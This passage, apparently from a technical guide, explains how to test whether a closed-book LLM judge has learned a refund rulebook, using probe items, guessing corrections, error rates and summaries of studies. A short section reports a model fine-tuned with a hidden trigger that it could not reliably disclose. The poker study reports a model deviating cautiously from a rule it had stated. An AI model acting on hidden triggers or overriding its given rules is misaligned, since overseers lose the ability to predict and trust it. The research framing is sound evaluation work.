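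Thomas and colleagues also asked the models to name the section of the code that contained each answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the correct section for 36.8% of 313 questions, Llama 3.3 for 6.6% and LLaMarine for 3.4%. A model can evidently answer questions about a rulebook well without being able to say where the rule is, which matters if a judge has to cite clauses. Giving three small commercial models web search raised their average score on looking up entries in the code's list of substances by 25 points, but did not change their average on the multiple-choice questions.

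Studies of policies trained into models have used free-form answers instead, as in the policy-referral test by Liu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues had Claude 4 check whether a trained model's references to its policy matched the original. These tests accept any wording, but their results depend on the grader.

*Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) describes a way to test separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can produce it. The memorisation test measures how predictable the fact's text is to the model, and a closed-book test asks for a phrase from that fact. A developer could run both tests on R3. If the rule's wording is highly predictable to the trained judge but the judge fails recall items about it, more training on the text probably won't help much.

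### Items from the refund rulebook

The table gives five types of true/false item for the refund rules. Each true statement has a mirrored version that is false.

| Type | True statement | Mirrored, false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The normal limit for refunds is 30 days after delivery. | The normal limit for refunds is 60 days after delivery. |
| Application | A jacket arrived in perfect condition. A reply granting a refund on day 41 fails. | A jacket arrived in perfect condition. A reply granting a refund on day 41 passes. |
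| Exception | A radio arrived with a broken dial that nobody had disclosed. A reply granting a refund on day 41 passes. | A radio arrived with a broken dial that nobody had disclosed. A reply granting a refund on day 41 fails. |
| Precedence | A kettle arrived with a loose lid, which the shop's listing had mentioned. A reply granting a refund on day 41 fails. | A kettle arrived with a loose lid, which the shop's listing had mentioned. A reply granting a refund on day 41 passes. |
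| Near-miss | A kettle arrived with a loose lid, which the shop had mentioned only by phone. A reply granting a refund on day 41 passes. | A kettle arrived with a loose lid, which the shop had mentioned only by phone. A reply granting a refund on day 41 fails. |

The last four are application items. A near-miss changes one detail so that a rule seems to apply but doesn't. Here the disclosure was made by phone, but R3 requires it in writing. Other near-misses would be a refund on exactly day 30, or an email about the fault that arrived after the sale.

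The pattern of errors says more than the total. A judge that had learned only the 30-day limit would get the application and precedence items right but miss the exception and near-miss items. One that had learned R1 and R2 would miss only the precedence item, and one that treated any mention of a fault as disclosure would miss only the near-miss. All three might answer the recall item correctly, because being able to state a rule doesn't guarantee being able to use it. In practice each type needs dozens of cases, with different products, dates and wording. (A counterfactual rule test, which a later section covers, changes the rule and keeps the case fixed.)

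Mirrored pairs, which contain one true and one false statement, guard against a judge's preference for one answer. A judge that answers "true" to everything gets half of the statements right. If the developer counts a pair only when both answers are correct, that judge scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%.

A multiple-choice item can include several specific mistakes as answer choices. For example, the judge might have to choose the correct result when the agent in the kettle case grants the refund on day 41 and gives no case number.

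- A: Fail, because the refund is late and the seller had disclosed the fault in writing.
- B: Pass, with a score of at most 3.
- C: Pass, with a score of up to 5.
- D: Fail, because there is no case number.

A is correct. B leaves out R3, and C leaves out both R3 and R4. D has the right verdict but gets R4 wrong, because R4 only limits the score of a reply that passes. A true/false item about the verdict alone would miss that mistake. However, *ActuBench* (2026), a test built on actuarial exam questions, points out that a model may succeed by recognising and eliminating implausible options, so a judge may choose correctly even if it can't work out the answer. The wrong options therefore have to look plausible to a judge that has learned only part of the rulebook.

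### What a score can prove

Some correct answers will be lucky. Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share q of the items and picks evenly among k options for the rest. Its expected score p is then q + (1 − q)/k. Solving for q gives the standard correction for guessing:

q = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Correcting for guessing lowers a score of 85% to 70% on true/false items and to 80% on four-option items. LLaMarine's 35.7% falls to about 14% if every question is treated as having four options.

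The correction assumes that the judge answers at random whenever it hasn't learned the rule an item tests. A judge that had learned R1 but not R2 would instead get every exception item wrong, for a corrected score of −100%. A strongly negative score on one type of item therefore suggests that the judge is consistently applying the wrong rule.

Chance also affects which items end up in the test. For n independent items, the 95% interval around a score p is roughly

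p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 85% on 200 items has a 95% confidence interval of about ±5 points. On true/false items, correcting for guessing lowers the score to 70% and doubles the interval to ±10 points. If the 200 items are divided equally among four rules, each rule has 50 items, and the interval around an uncorrected 85% is about ±10 points. Mirrored statements and rewordings of one case add less information than new cases, so a test with many of them has a wider interval than the formula gives.

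The formula fails for a perfect score, where it gives an interval of zero width. A judge with a true error rate of e gets all 100 items right with probability (1 − e)^100. This probability is 5% when e is about 3%, so a judge that makes no errors on 100 items could still have an error rate of about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 items without an error.

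*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the general version of this calculation, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, to decide when a judge may rely on its memory. The judges are general models that give true/false verdicts on answers to factual questions. When a judge is confident enough, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise the judge searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure it abstains. The system sets the confidence thresholds by applying the bound to cases with known answers. With a permitted error rate of 20%, Qwen3-14B could settle about 45% of the cases in one set of trivia questions without searching.

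Badshah and colleagues note that trying many thresholds on the same cases weakens the guarantee, and they report a stricter version that corrects for this. The same problem arises when a developer trains 20 versions of a judge and picks the one with the best probe score. The developer then needs a fresh set of items to calculate an interval for the chosen version.

### False accepts and false rejects

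Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake that have different consequences. The false-accept rate is the share of rule-breaking cases that a judge passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of compliant cases that it fails. If 100 of 1,000 replies break the refund rules, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate but has a false-accept rate of 100%. The two rates also help identify which rules a judge hasn't learned. A judge that has learned R1 and R2 but not R3 will produce false accepts, while one that has learned only R1 will produce false rejects.

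Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured these rates for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, with the marking criteria in its prompt. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims, so that the correct verdict on every claim was certain. For the 180 answers where the judge's output was readable, it was wrong on 4.7% of the claims. Nearly all of its errors were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were there. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite.

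Measuring the rates requires correct verdicts to compare with, and those are expensive. Some evaluators therefore report a reliability coefficient, which they can calculate from the judge's own verdicts. A common one for yes/no items is KR-20:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j)/σ²)

K is the number of checklist lines, p_j is the share of answers that got a "yes" on line j, and σ² is the variance of the answers' total scores. The coefficient is high when the lines tend to rank the answers in the same order. The formula does not compare verdicts with the correct ones.

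Zhu calculated KR-20 for the same answers using the judge's verdicts (0.5223) and the correct verdicts (0.5231), so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable than this one. The coefficient depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.7%, changing the spread of the answers moved it from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with 20% errors on a varied set of answers got about the same coefficient (0.457) as one with 10% errors on a narrower set (0.451). The real judge nearly matched the correct verdicts partly by coincidence, because its errors clustered in a way that raised its coefficient. This is another reason not to use the coefficient to assess a judge.

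### Effects of the question format

In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same 300 school arithmetic problems and 300 logic puzzles as short-answer, multiple-choice and true/false questions. The multiple-choice questions had five options, the last of which was "something else". Trained students marked the models' reasoning separately from the final choice. The table shows the arithmetic results in pairs, with the share of correct choices first and the share with fully correct reasoning second.

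| Model | Short answer | Listed number correct | "Something else" correct | "True" correct | "False" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 91% / 94% | 98% / 93% | 93% / 95% | 97% / 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 84% / 81% | 17% / 80% | 76% / 78% | 97% / 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 77% / 81% | 19% / 77% | 74% / 77% | 86% / 77% |
| Gemma 7B | 59% | 67% / 61% | 2% / 54% | 98% / 57% | 10% / 46% |
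| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 11% / 46% | 5% / 42% | 48% / 54% | 37% / 49% |

Gemma was almost always right when the correct answer was "true" and almost always wrong when it was "false". Its reasoning was right about half the time in both conditions, so the difference comes mostly from a preference for "true". Mirrored pairs would have revealed this preference, since Gemma can't have got more than 10% of them right. GPT-3.5 had the opposite preference on the logic puzzles, getting 16% right when the answer was "true" and 93% when it was "false".

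Models could also reason correctly and then choose the wrong option. GPT-3.5 worked out 80% of the problems where the right number wasn't listed, but chose "something else" for only 17%. Models also chose the right option after faulty reasoning, either because they guessed before reasoning or because they made a small error and picked the nearest option. On logic puzzles where the answer was "false", GPT-4o chose correctly 97% of the time but reasoned correctly only 68% of the time. The false statements contained a random wrong answer, which a model can often reject without finding the right one. A false statement about a 900-day limit would be a poor test of a refund judge for the same reason.

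These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest was already much less sensitive to format in arithmetic. The problem still matters for closed-book judges because developers tend to build them from small models. The dangerous-goods test, run in 2026, also found a gap between formats. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, scored 66% on multiple-choice questions and 44% on open-ended versions of many of the same questions. Correcting for guessing lowers the 66% to about 55%, so luck explains perhaps half of the gap.

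A model's judgment can depend on how it has to answer. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside five open general-purpose models. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "no" when asked whether they were similar.

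Feldhus and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with different correct ratings and traced which internal connections caused the model's output to change. They repeated this with yes/no or similar labels. The two formats shared many of the important components, mainly in the middle and later layers. The researchers call this shared part the latent evaluator. Other components, mostly near the output, were specific to one format and turned the judgment into a number or a word. In four of the five models, disabling the shared part destroyed the ability to judge and usually damaged factual knowledge less than disabling a random set of components of the same size.

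They then copied the shared part's activity from a prompt that would get a top rating into a yes/no prompt that would normally get a "no". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer in at least 99% of cases on three of the five tasks. The researchers conclude that the judgment is stable but the final step, which converts it to the requested format, is fragile. The evidence for this is strong in Qwen2.5-7B but much weaker in other models. In Gemma-3-27B, the transfer worked 97% of the time on sentence similarity but at most about 5% of the time on the other tasks. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the output step but acknowledge that the shared part's activity could itself depend on the format in those cases.

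If they are right, a judge could have learned a rule and still fail true/false questions about it, or pass those questions and then give inaccurate scores out of five. Developers should therefore include test items in the format the judge will use in practice.

Unreadable answers can distort a test as well. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary, about 24% of one judge's verdicts couldn't be extracted from its text. Forcing the output into a fixed structure made at least 99.8% of verdicts valid for every judge. This would help with judges that no longer answer in the expected form, like the model whose exam score fell to 9% after training on questions and answers.

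### Asking more than once

One correct answer may also be a lucky run. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in families of four variants with the same logic but different details. Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

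pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83% but a pass^4 of only 33%. Multiplying this figure across the four variants gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 from 93.4% to 73.7%. If Astra's errors had been spread randomly, it would have scored only about 70%, so they must have been concentrated in a few questions. Across all models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and half from answers that varied between runs. Repeating a question reveals only the inconsistent answers. Testing variants is just as important, because when a stronger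 model failed a family, usually only one variant caused the failure.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for a judge that reads text. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On families with text alone, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure. But a rulebook test should check for some of the other errors. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. A refund judge could make the same mistake on a near-miss item. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by small models, the model worked out the right result and then wrote down a different one.

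### Answers verified by a formal reasoner

A probe test needs a correct answer key, and people can easily make mistakes when writing hundreds of items by hand. A language model can write them faster, but it may misapply the rules being tested. Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI*, avoid this risk by starting from an ontology, a formal description of a field's concepts and how they relate. A program called a reasoner can determine what follows from it.

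One of their examples defines a grain boundary, the surface where crystals meet in a material, as having exactly two crystals as members, each with an angle of misalignment. This definition becomes the correct option. To create wrong ones, their software changes a number, a category or a word such as "exactly", and the reasoner sorts the results into four usable types:

- A contradiction can't be true together with the definition, such as "exactly three crystals".
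- An unsupported statement is possible but doesn't follow, such as "exactly two alloy crystals".
- A weakened statement is true but too general, such as "some crystal" instead of "exactly two".
- An unrelated statement is true but describes something else, such as what the grain boundary is part of.

The software discards versions that are equivalent to the definition, or stricter but still implied by the ontology, because these are also correct. One language model then improves the wording, and another rates the quality of the finished questions. The method produced 112, 2,491 and 15,216 questions from three ontologies. Six models scored between 41.1% and 76.8%, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

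Two of the four types of wrong option are true statements. They count as wrong only because another option gives the definition, so the question has to ask specifically for the definition. If the question is badly worded, a model would be marked wrong for correct logic. The language model that improves the wording could also change the meaning, although it works from the formal expression.

The refund rules are simple enough to check without an ontology. A refund can be on time or late, and the item can be sound, faulty with written disclosure, or faulty without it, which makes six combinations. Exactly two of them fail under the condition given earlier: a late refund for a sound item, and a late refund for a fault that the seller disclosed. A short program could generate any number of cases and their answers from these combinations. Verification only guarantees that the answer key matches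 the encoded rules, so if someone encoded R3 wrongly, every question that depends on it would have the wrong answer.

### The judge as a hidden solver

How should a judge's score on application items relate to its accuracy when it grades someone else's work? Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, propose a mathematical model for judges that have no answer key. The idea is that such a judge has to solve the problem itself before it can mark a solution. The model has three assumptions:

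- The judge works out its own answer independently of the candidate's, and gets it right with probability c, its competence.
- If the judge's answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
- The judge approves the candidate's answer only if it matches its own.

A correct candidate answer gets approval with probability c, so the false-reject rate is 1 − c. A wrong one gets approval only when the judge has made the same mistake, which happens with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). That is the false-accept rate. Chen and colleagues combine the two in the AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

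AUC = ½ (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)) = ½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

An AUC of 0.5 means that the judge can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it always can. The formula is equivalent to applying the correction for guessing to c, halving the result and adding 0.5. With four possible answers (k = 4) and a competence of 85% (c = 0.85), the judge rejects 15% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.90. With two possible answers, both error rates are 15% and the AUC is 0.85. When c falls to 1/k, the level of random guessing, the AUC is 0.5.

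A competence above 1/k is necessary but may not be enough, because the assumption about errors is generous. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If ρ (rho) is the probability that the judge's answer matches a wrong candidate answer, then

AUC = ½ (1 + c − ρ)

In the example with four answers, ρ could be as high as 15% instead of 5%, which would triple the false accepts. A refund judge and a customer-service agent built from the same model might both overlook R3, and the judge would then approve the agent's replies that break it.

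Chen and colleagues tested the model on a system that repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps the versions that do better. They recorded judges' scores but did not use them to decide which versions to keep. On research mathematics, where the judges' competence was close to the guessing level, they did no better than chance. They were usable on factual questions and graduate science. Published benchmark scores overstated the judges' competence. In a further test, the judges did decide which changes to keep. Those that had failed the competence check accepted harmful changes, while one that had passed erred only by rejecting too many changes.

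The study also identifies a way to overrate a judge. If correct answers come mostly from easy questions, a judge can get an AUC above 0.5 by giving every answer to an easy question a high rating, without reading the answers. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes this effect. A refund test can do this by showing the judge the same case twice, once with a reply granting the refund and once with a reply refusing it, provided the rulebook also says when a refusal is wrong.

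Chen and colleagues restrict the model to questions with a single correct answer and exclude judging with a rubric or outside evidence. A rubric supplies a standard that the judge doesn't have to work out, and some checks are far easier than solving a problem. A closed-book refund judge falls partly outside these limits. It has to recall the rules and reach its own answer when deciding whether a late refund is allowed, much as the model assumes. But applying R4's cap to a passing reply only requires remembering the cap and looking for a case number. The judge's score on application items can therefore give a rough forecast for R1 to R3, but the formula can't replace measuring false accepts and false rejects on graded replies.

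## Stating a rule, applying it and giving the right reason

A judge that can state a rule and reach the verdict it implies may or may not be able to reach that verdict by following the steps the rule prescribes.

### Three abilities in the kettle case

In the kettle example, the first ability is stating that the exception for faulty goods lapses if the seller disclosed the fault in writing before the sale (R3). The second is failing the reply that grants a refund on day 41. The third is failing it for the right reasons: the refund is late, the loose lid is a fault that would normally excuse the delay, and the listing had disclosed the fault.

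A judge that can recite R3 but doesn't connect it with the product listing can state the rule, but can't apply it or give the right reason. A judge that states R3 and gives the reply a failing grade, but only because it considers a loose lid too trivial to count as a fault, can state and apply the rule but gives the wrong reason.

A model can also apply a rule it can't state. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) cites experiments in which models often got unseen cases right without recovering the general rule behind them. Similarly, the agents that Liu and colleagues trained only on trajectories completed some tasks under a policy they couldn't answer questions about. *Beyond Prediction* adds that the examples may cause such failures if they fit several rules equally well. A developer can expect a judge trained on marked cases to state R3 only if those cases rule out other explanations of the marks.

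The simplest way to measure the difference is to subtract one score from the other. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) does this for questions about characters in stories, comparing what a model says a character believes with how well it uses that belief to predict or evaluate actions:

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

A refund judge that scores 95% on recall items and 70% on application items has a gap of 25 points. Developers have to report both scores alongside the gap, because a judge that scores 40% on both has no gap. The gap also doesn't show whether the judge misapplied rules it could state. To find that out, a developer needs the application error rate on only the rules the judge stated correctly.

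### Correct definitions and wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of error rate for seven general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers asked each model to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct.

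The models then had to classify examples as true instances of each concept or not, generate examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples to make them qualify or not qualify. Like a closed-book judge, the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, but the concepts were widely known rather than one company's rules.

The researchers counted errors only for concepts that a model had defined correctly:

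error rate = wrong uses of correctly defined concepts / all uses of correctly defined concepts

This excludes concepts the model didn't know. For classification, where guessing gets half the answers right, they doubled the error rate so that 1 means the model did no better than guessing. Their overall figure of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. The table undoes the doubling, so every figure in it is the share of wrong answers.

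| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Classification is the closest task to judging. If these rates carried over, a judge that answered a recall item correctly would still get more than a quarter of the related cases wrong. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did only slightly better at classification than the other models.

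Mancoridis and colleagues found that a model was only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right if it had answered a few application questions correctly as well as giving the definition, rather than giving the definition alone. But ten in a row is a demanding target, because a model with 95% accuracy reaches it only 60% of the time if errors are independent.

They also tested whether the models had one consistent but mistaken idea of a concept or several conflicting ones. Each model wrote an example or a counterexample and then classified it in a separate prompt. The classification contradicted what the model had set out to write about 11% of the time overall, from 1.5% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, to 32% for GPT-4o. A developer could run this check on a refund judge without an answer key, by asking it to write a reply that breaks the rules because of R3 and then to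 grade that reply. But a judge that always treats a phone call as written disclosure would pass the check.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study has no human baseline, although students also memorise definitions they can't apply. It also objects that the doubling makes the errors look larger, and that part of the psychology data consists of 40 Reddit posts labelled by hired experts. The post mistakenly halves the figures for all three tasks, when the study's note says that only classification was doubled. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

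The study claims that no human would make this combination of errors, but it supports this only with selected examples, and the missing baseline weakens the claim. The baseline matters less for testing judges, where the question is whether a model that can define a concept can also use it. The labels are a greater concern, because experts can reasonably disagree about whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

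No one seems to have published results from repeating the test with newer models. All seven models in the table date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are poor estimates of how current models would perform.

### Finding the step that fails

You can't tell from a wrong verdict alone whether the judge failed to recall the rule or failed to reason from it. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* separates these failures by doing part of the work for the model. Researchers at Hitachi trained Qwen2.5-72B on the manuals for JP1, the company's IT management software, and gave it ten customer questions that had been too difficult for the service desk. They divided the task into recalling the relevant facts from the model's weights, reasoning from those facts to a conclusion, and writing a full answer.

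In one version of the test, the prompt included the relevant passages from the manuals, and in another, the conclusions an expert would draw from them. If supplying the result of a step raises the score, the model couldn't do that step properly on its own.

After three passes through the manuals, the trained model did as well without help as the original model did with the right passages in its prompt. The researchers conclude that training solved the elicitation problem. But only 39% of the trained model's answers were correct. Supplying the conclusions raised its score considerably but not to 100%, so both reasoning and composing were still weak. GPT-4o, which had no special training on the manuals, scored over 90% when given the conclusions.

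Experts also rated answers to 20 questions, including the original ten. They found ten of the trained model's answers useful, compared with seven each from the original model with and without retrieval, and eight from GPT-4o. None was good enough to send to a customer unchanged.

The researchers also varied the amount of training on questions and answers. With less of it, the model predicted the text of the manuals better but did slightly worse on closed-book questions about the facts in them.

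The figures come from only ten questions and one product, but the method would suit a refund judge well. A developer could run the kettle case with no rules in the prompt, then with R1 to R4, and then with R1 to R4 plus a note that the listing counts as written disclosure. If the rules alone correct the verdict, the judge had probably failed to recall R3. If only the note corrects it, the judge had trouble connecting the rule with the listing. The second run can mislead, though. *When Context Returns* reported that a model that has internalised a text may do worse when that text is put back in the prompt.

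### Learning to act on a description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran early experiments on whether a model can follow a rule after only reading about it in training, reported in *Taken out of context*. They called this ability out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to use information from its training that is absent from the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of seven imaginary chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. They then gave the model an ordinary English question and asked it to reply as Pangolin, without writing any reasoning first.

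Models trained on one version of each description failed. Training on 300 paraphrases of each description made the method work, and larger models did better. But when the prompt named only the company that made Pangolin, the model had to combine two facts and succeeded only some of the time. These models are long obsolete, but newer methods still use paraphrasing, including the category-aware training that Liu and colleagues used.

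Later studies also found that models can learn a description from behaviour. Models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could describe the function in words, and models trained to choose risky options could report that they were risk-takers. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the cause of this ability in Gemma 3 12B. In many cases, fine-tuning had mostly pushed the model's internal activity in a single direction, towards a concept the model already had, such as caution. The researchers got much the same behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to that activity.

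A refund judge could learn a general tendency to be strict this way, and it would score well on a test where most late refunds break the rules. But to apply R3, it has to treat disclosed and undisclosed faults differently. The study included one conditional task, in which the model should take risks only if the prompt contained a trigger. Even a fixed vector could produce this behaviour on new examples similar to the training data, apparently because other parts of the network responded differently when the trigger was present. But the model couldn't reliably report that it had a trigger, whether it was trained with the vector or with ordinary fine-tuning.

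### Deciding against a rule the model has just stated

Sometimes a model has the right rule and the right facts in front of it and still decides otherwise. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this with Texas Hold'em poker, using a rule that compares two numbers. Equity is the player's estimated chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the cost of staying in, divided by the size of the pot after the player has paid it. The rule was:

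- Fold if equity is below the pot odds.
- Raise if equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05.
- Otherwise call, which means paying to stay in without raising the bet.

The prompt contained this rule, so the test was open-book. Each model had to write its equity estimate, its pot odds estimate, the rule and its decision on separate lines, so a program could check whether the decision followed from the model's own numbers.

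Claude Haiku 4.5 made 1,928 decisions that the program could read in full, and 62% of them matched the simulator's recommended action. Wang examined 653 of the errors. The model misestimated its equity in 38% of them, and another 29% were borderline cases. In the remaining 33%, the model stated reasonable numbers and the correct rule but chose an action that contradicted them. In one hand, it estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, which clearly meant it should raise. It called instead, and gave the hand's "marginal strength" as the reason.

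All but one of these 218 misapplications were on the cautious side, whereas trouble with arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions. Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the quality of the hand. In a direct comparison, this reduced misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Haiku was evidently able to follow the rule in many of the hands where it hadn't, but some of its preference for caution remained despite the instruction.

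The problem was much rarer in DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason before answering. It misapplied the rule in 3.1% of its readable decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku in the same kind of test. Only 62% of its responses were readable, but Wang argues that the rest are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The study also reports that adding the rule to the prompt didn't reliably improve play, but this result is less convincing. That prompt let the model call or raise whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, while the scoring required a raise above the 0.05 margin, so a model could follow its instructions exactly and still lose marks.

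The rule is a simplified guide to poker, so a cautious player might have good reasons to ignore it, but a judge isn't supposed to improve on its rulebook. If a judge departed from refund rules, the reason would probably be sympathy for someone whose new kettle has a loose lid. A developer could add an instruction to apply the rules as written, even when the result seems harsh. This would add only a few tokens to a closed-book judge's prompt, though Wang's experiment doesn't show whether it works for rules in the weights.

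*MalruleLib* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in mathematics. Models had to predict the answers of a student who follows an incorrect procedure, and they often failed even when the prompt described the procedure. The study attributes this partly to training that rewards correct answers, and suggests that worked examples may teach such procedures better than descriptions do. Models may also need worked examples to learn a company rule that conflicts with their ordinary sense of fairness.

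### Right decisions with missing grounds

Misapplied rules tend to produce wrong decisions, which are easier to notice than correct decisions with poor justifications. In *RGDT-Bench* (2026), Zhao, Xu and colleagues give the example of a claim that two models correctly reject. One rejects it for a missed deadline, overlooking a valid waiver. The other takes the waiver into account and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it.

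The researchers gave six open models 904 prompts about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. Each prompt included the relevant rules and facts. Another language model extracted the claims from the reasoning in each response. A program then checked whether the tested model had used the required rules, judged every required condition correctly, supported those judgments with evidence and combined them properly. Three experts reviewed a sample, and their combined judgments matched the automatic labels 87% of the time.

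On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete justifications. The rate ranged from 24.8% for the larger Qwen3.5 model to 76.7% for the smaller of two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The most common reason was that the models did not use the required rules.

The 40.2% includes decisions whose justification was sound at every step but left out something on the reference list, as well as decisions made for the wrong reason. For a refund on day 12, a judge could reasonably say only that the refund is on time, but a checklist that also required a finding on whether the item was faulty would mark this as incomplete. The share of correct decisions that rested on actual mistakes must therefore be lower, though it can't be calculated from the study's main figure. Explicitly asking the models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence reduced the gap by at most two points on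 average, so vague instructions didn't cause most of it.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether 15 LLM judges and three models trained to score answers could spot the incomplete justifications. When all the decisions were correct, the best model had an AUC of 0.57, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol had an AUC of 0.71 when the set included wrong decisions but 0.56 when it didn't, so much of its apparent skill came from noticing that a decision was wrong. Llama 3.1 70B caught only about 10% of the incomplete justifications.

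Training helped. A nine-billion-parameter model scored 0.69 when trained on whether justifications were complete, and 0.59 when trained only on whether decisions were correct. At the threshold the researchers chose, the higher-scoring model still caught only a third of the incomplete justifications. A company that used a second language model to audit its refund judge's explanations would miss many faults, even if the auditor could read the rules.

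### Judgments that follow a rule's text and purpose

Other experiments suggest that models do respond to what a rule means. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, studied cases where a rule's wording and its purpose conflict. For example, a restaurant might ban dogs to stop pets from disturbing customers. A well-behaved guide dog breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, and a squawking parrot does the reverse. People tend to weigh both wording and purpose when they decide whether someone broke the rule.

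The researchers compared 115 people with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on four rules of this kind. Some participants and model runs got scenarios that were already online, and the rest got new ones written after the models' training data ended. A rule's text and its purpose both affected every model's ratings, in old and new scenarios. People unexpectedly gave the text slightly less weight in the new scenarios. All four models shifted in the same direction, but by more. Memorised answers to the published scenarios could hardly have produced this shift.

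The researchers repeated the test with newer and mostly smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, while varying the instructions and reversing the rating scale. Each model's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.78 or higher, with a median of 0.91. In a further experiment, most reasoning models showed no detectable change when set to reason for longer. At least for simple rules, a model doesn't seem to need long written reasoning to respond to a rule's meaning.

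The models were less robust to instructions about time limits. Telling a model that it has four seconds to answer doesn't change how long it computes, but this kind of instruction affected the verdicts of two of the four older models and all four newer ones.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) also found that models' outputs shifted in the direction predicted by the rules' meaning, across three families of rules. Compliance was lower for harder rules, but according to the paper, outputs alone can't show whether a model lacked the rule or had trouble producing the right form.

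These results are good evidence that models do more than match the surface wording of a rule. But in the restaurant scenarios the rule is in the prompt, and each rule is a single sentence without exceptions, so they provide little evidence about whether a closed-book judge can recall R3 and let it override R2.

Agreement with people can also be the wrong goal. In the near-miss case, the shop mentioned the loose lid only by phone, but the customer still knew about the fault, so the likely purpose of R3 was met. A judge that considered this purpose might apply R3 even though its wording doesn't cover the case, and wrongly fail the reply. If the wording is meant to take priority over the purpose, the rulebook should specify this, and the training cases should include conflicts between the two.

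### What a correct explanation proves

Suppose a closed-book judge fails the kettle reply and explains that the refund was late, the loose lid was a fault, and the listing had disclosed it in writing. Does this show that the judge used R3?

The explanation is good evidence that the judge has learned R3, because the prompt contains no rules and a model is unlikely to guess that this particular shop requires written disclosure. An open-book judge could have copied the rule. The explanation also shows that the judge can connect the rule with this listing, but it doesn't show that R3 determined the verdict.

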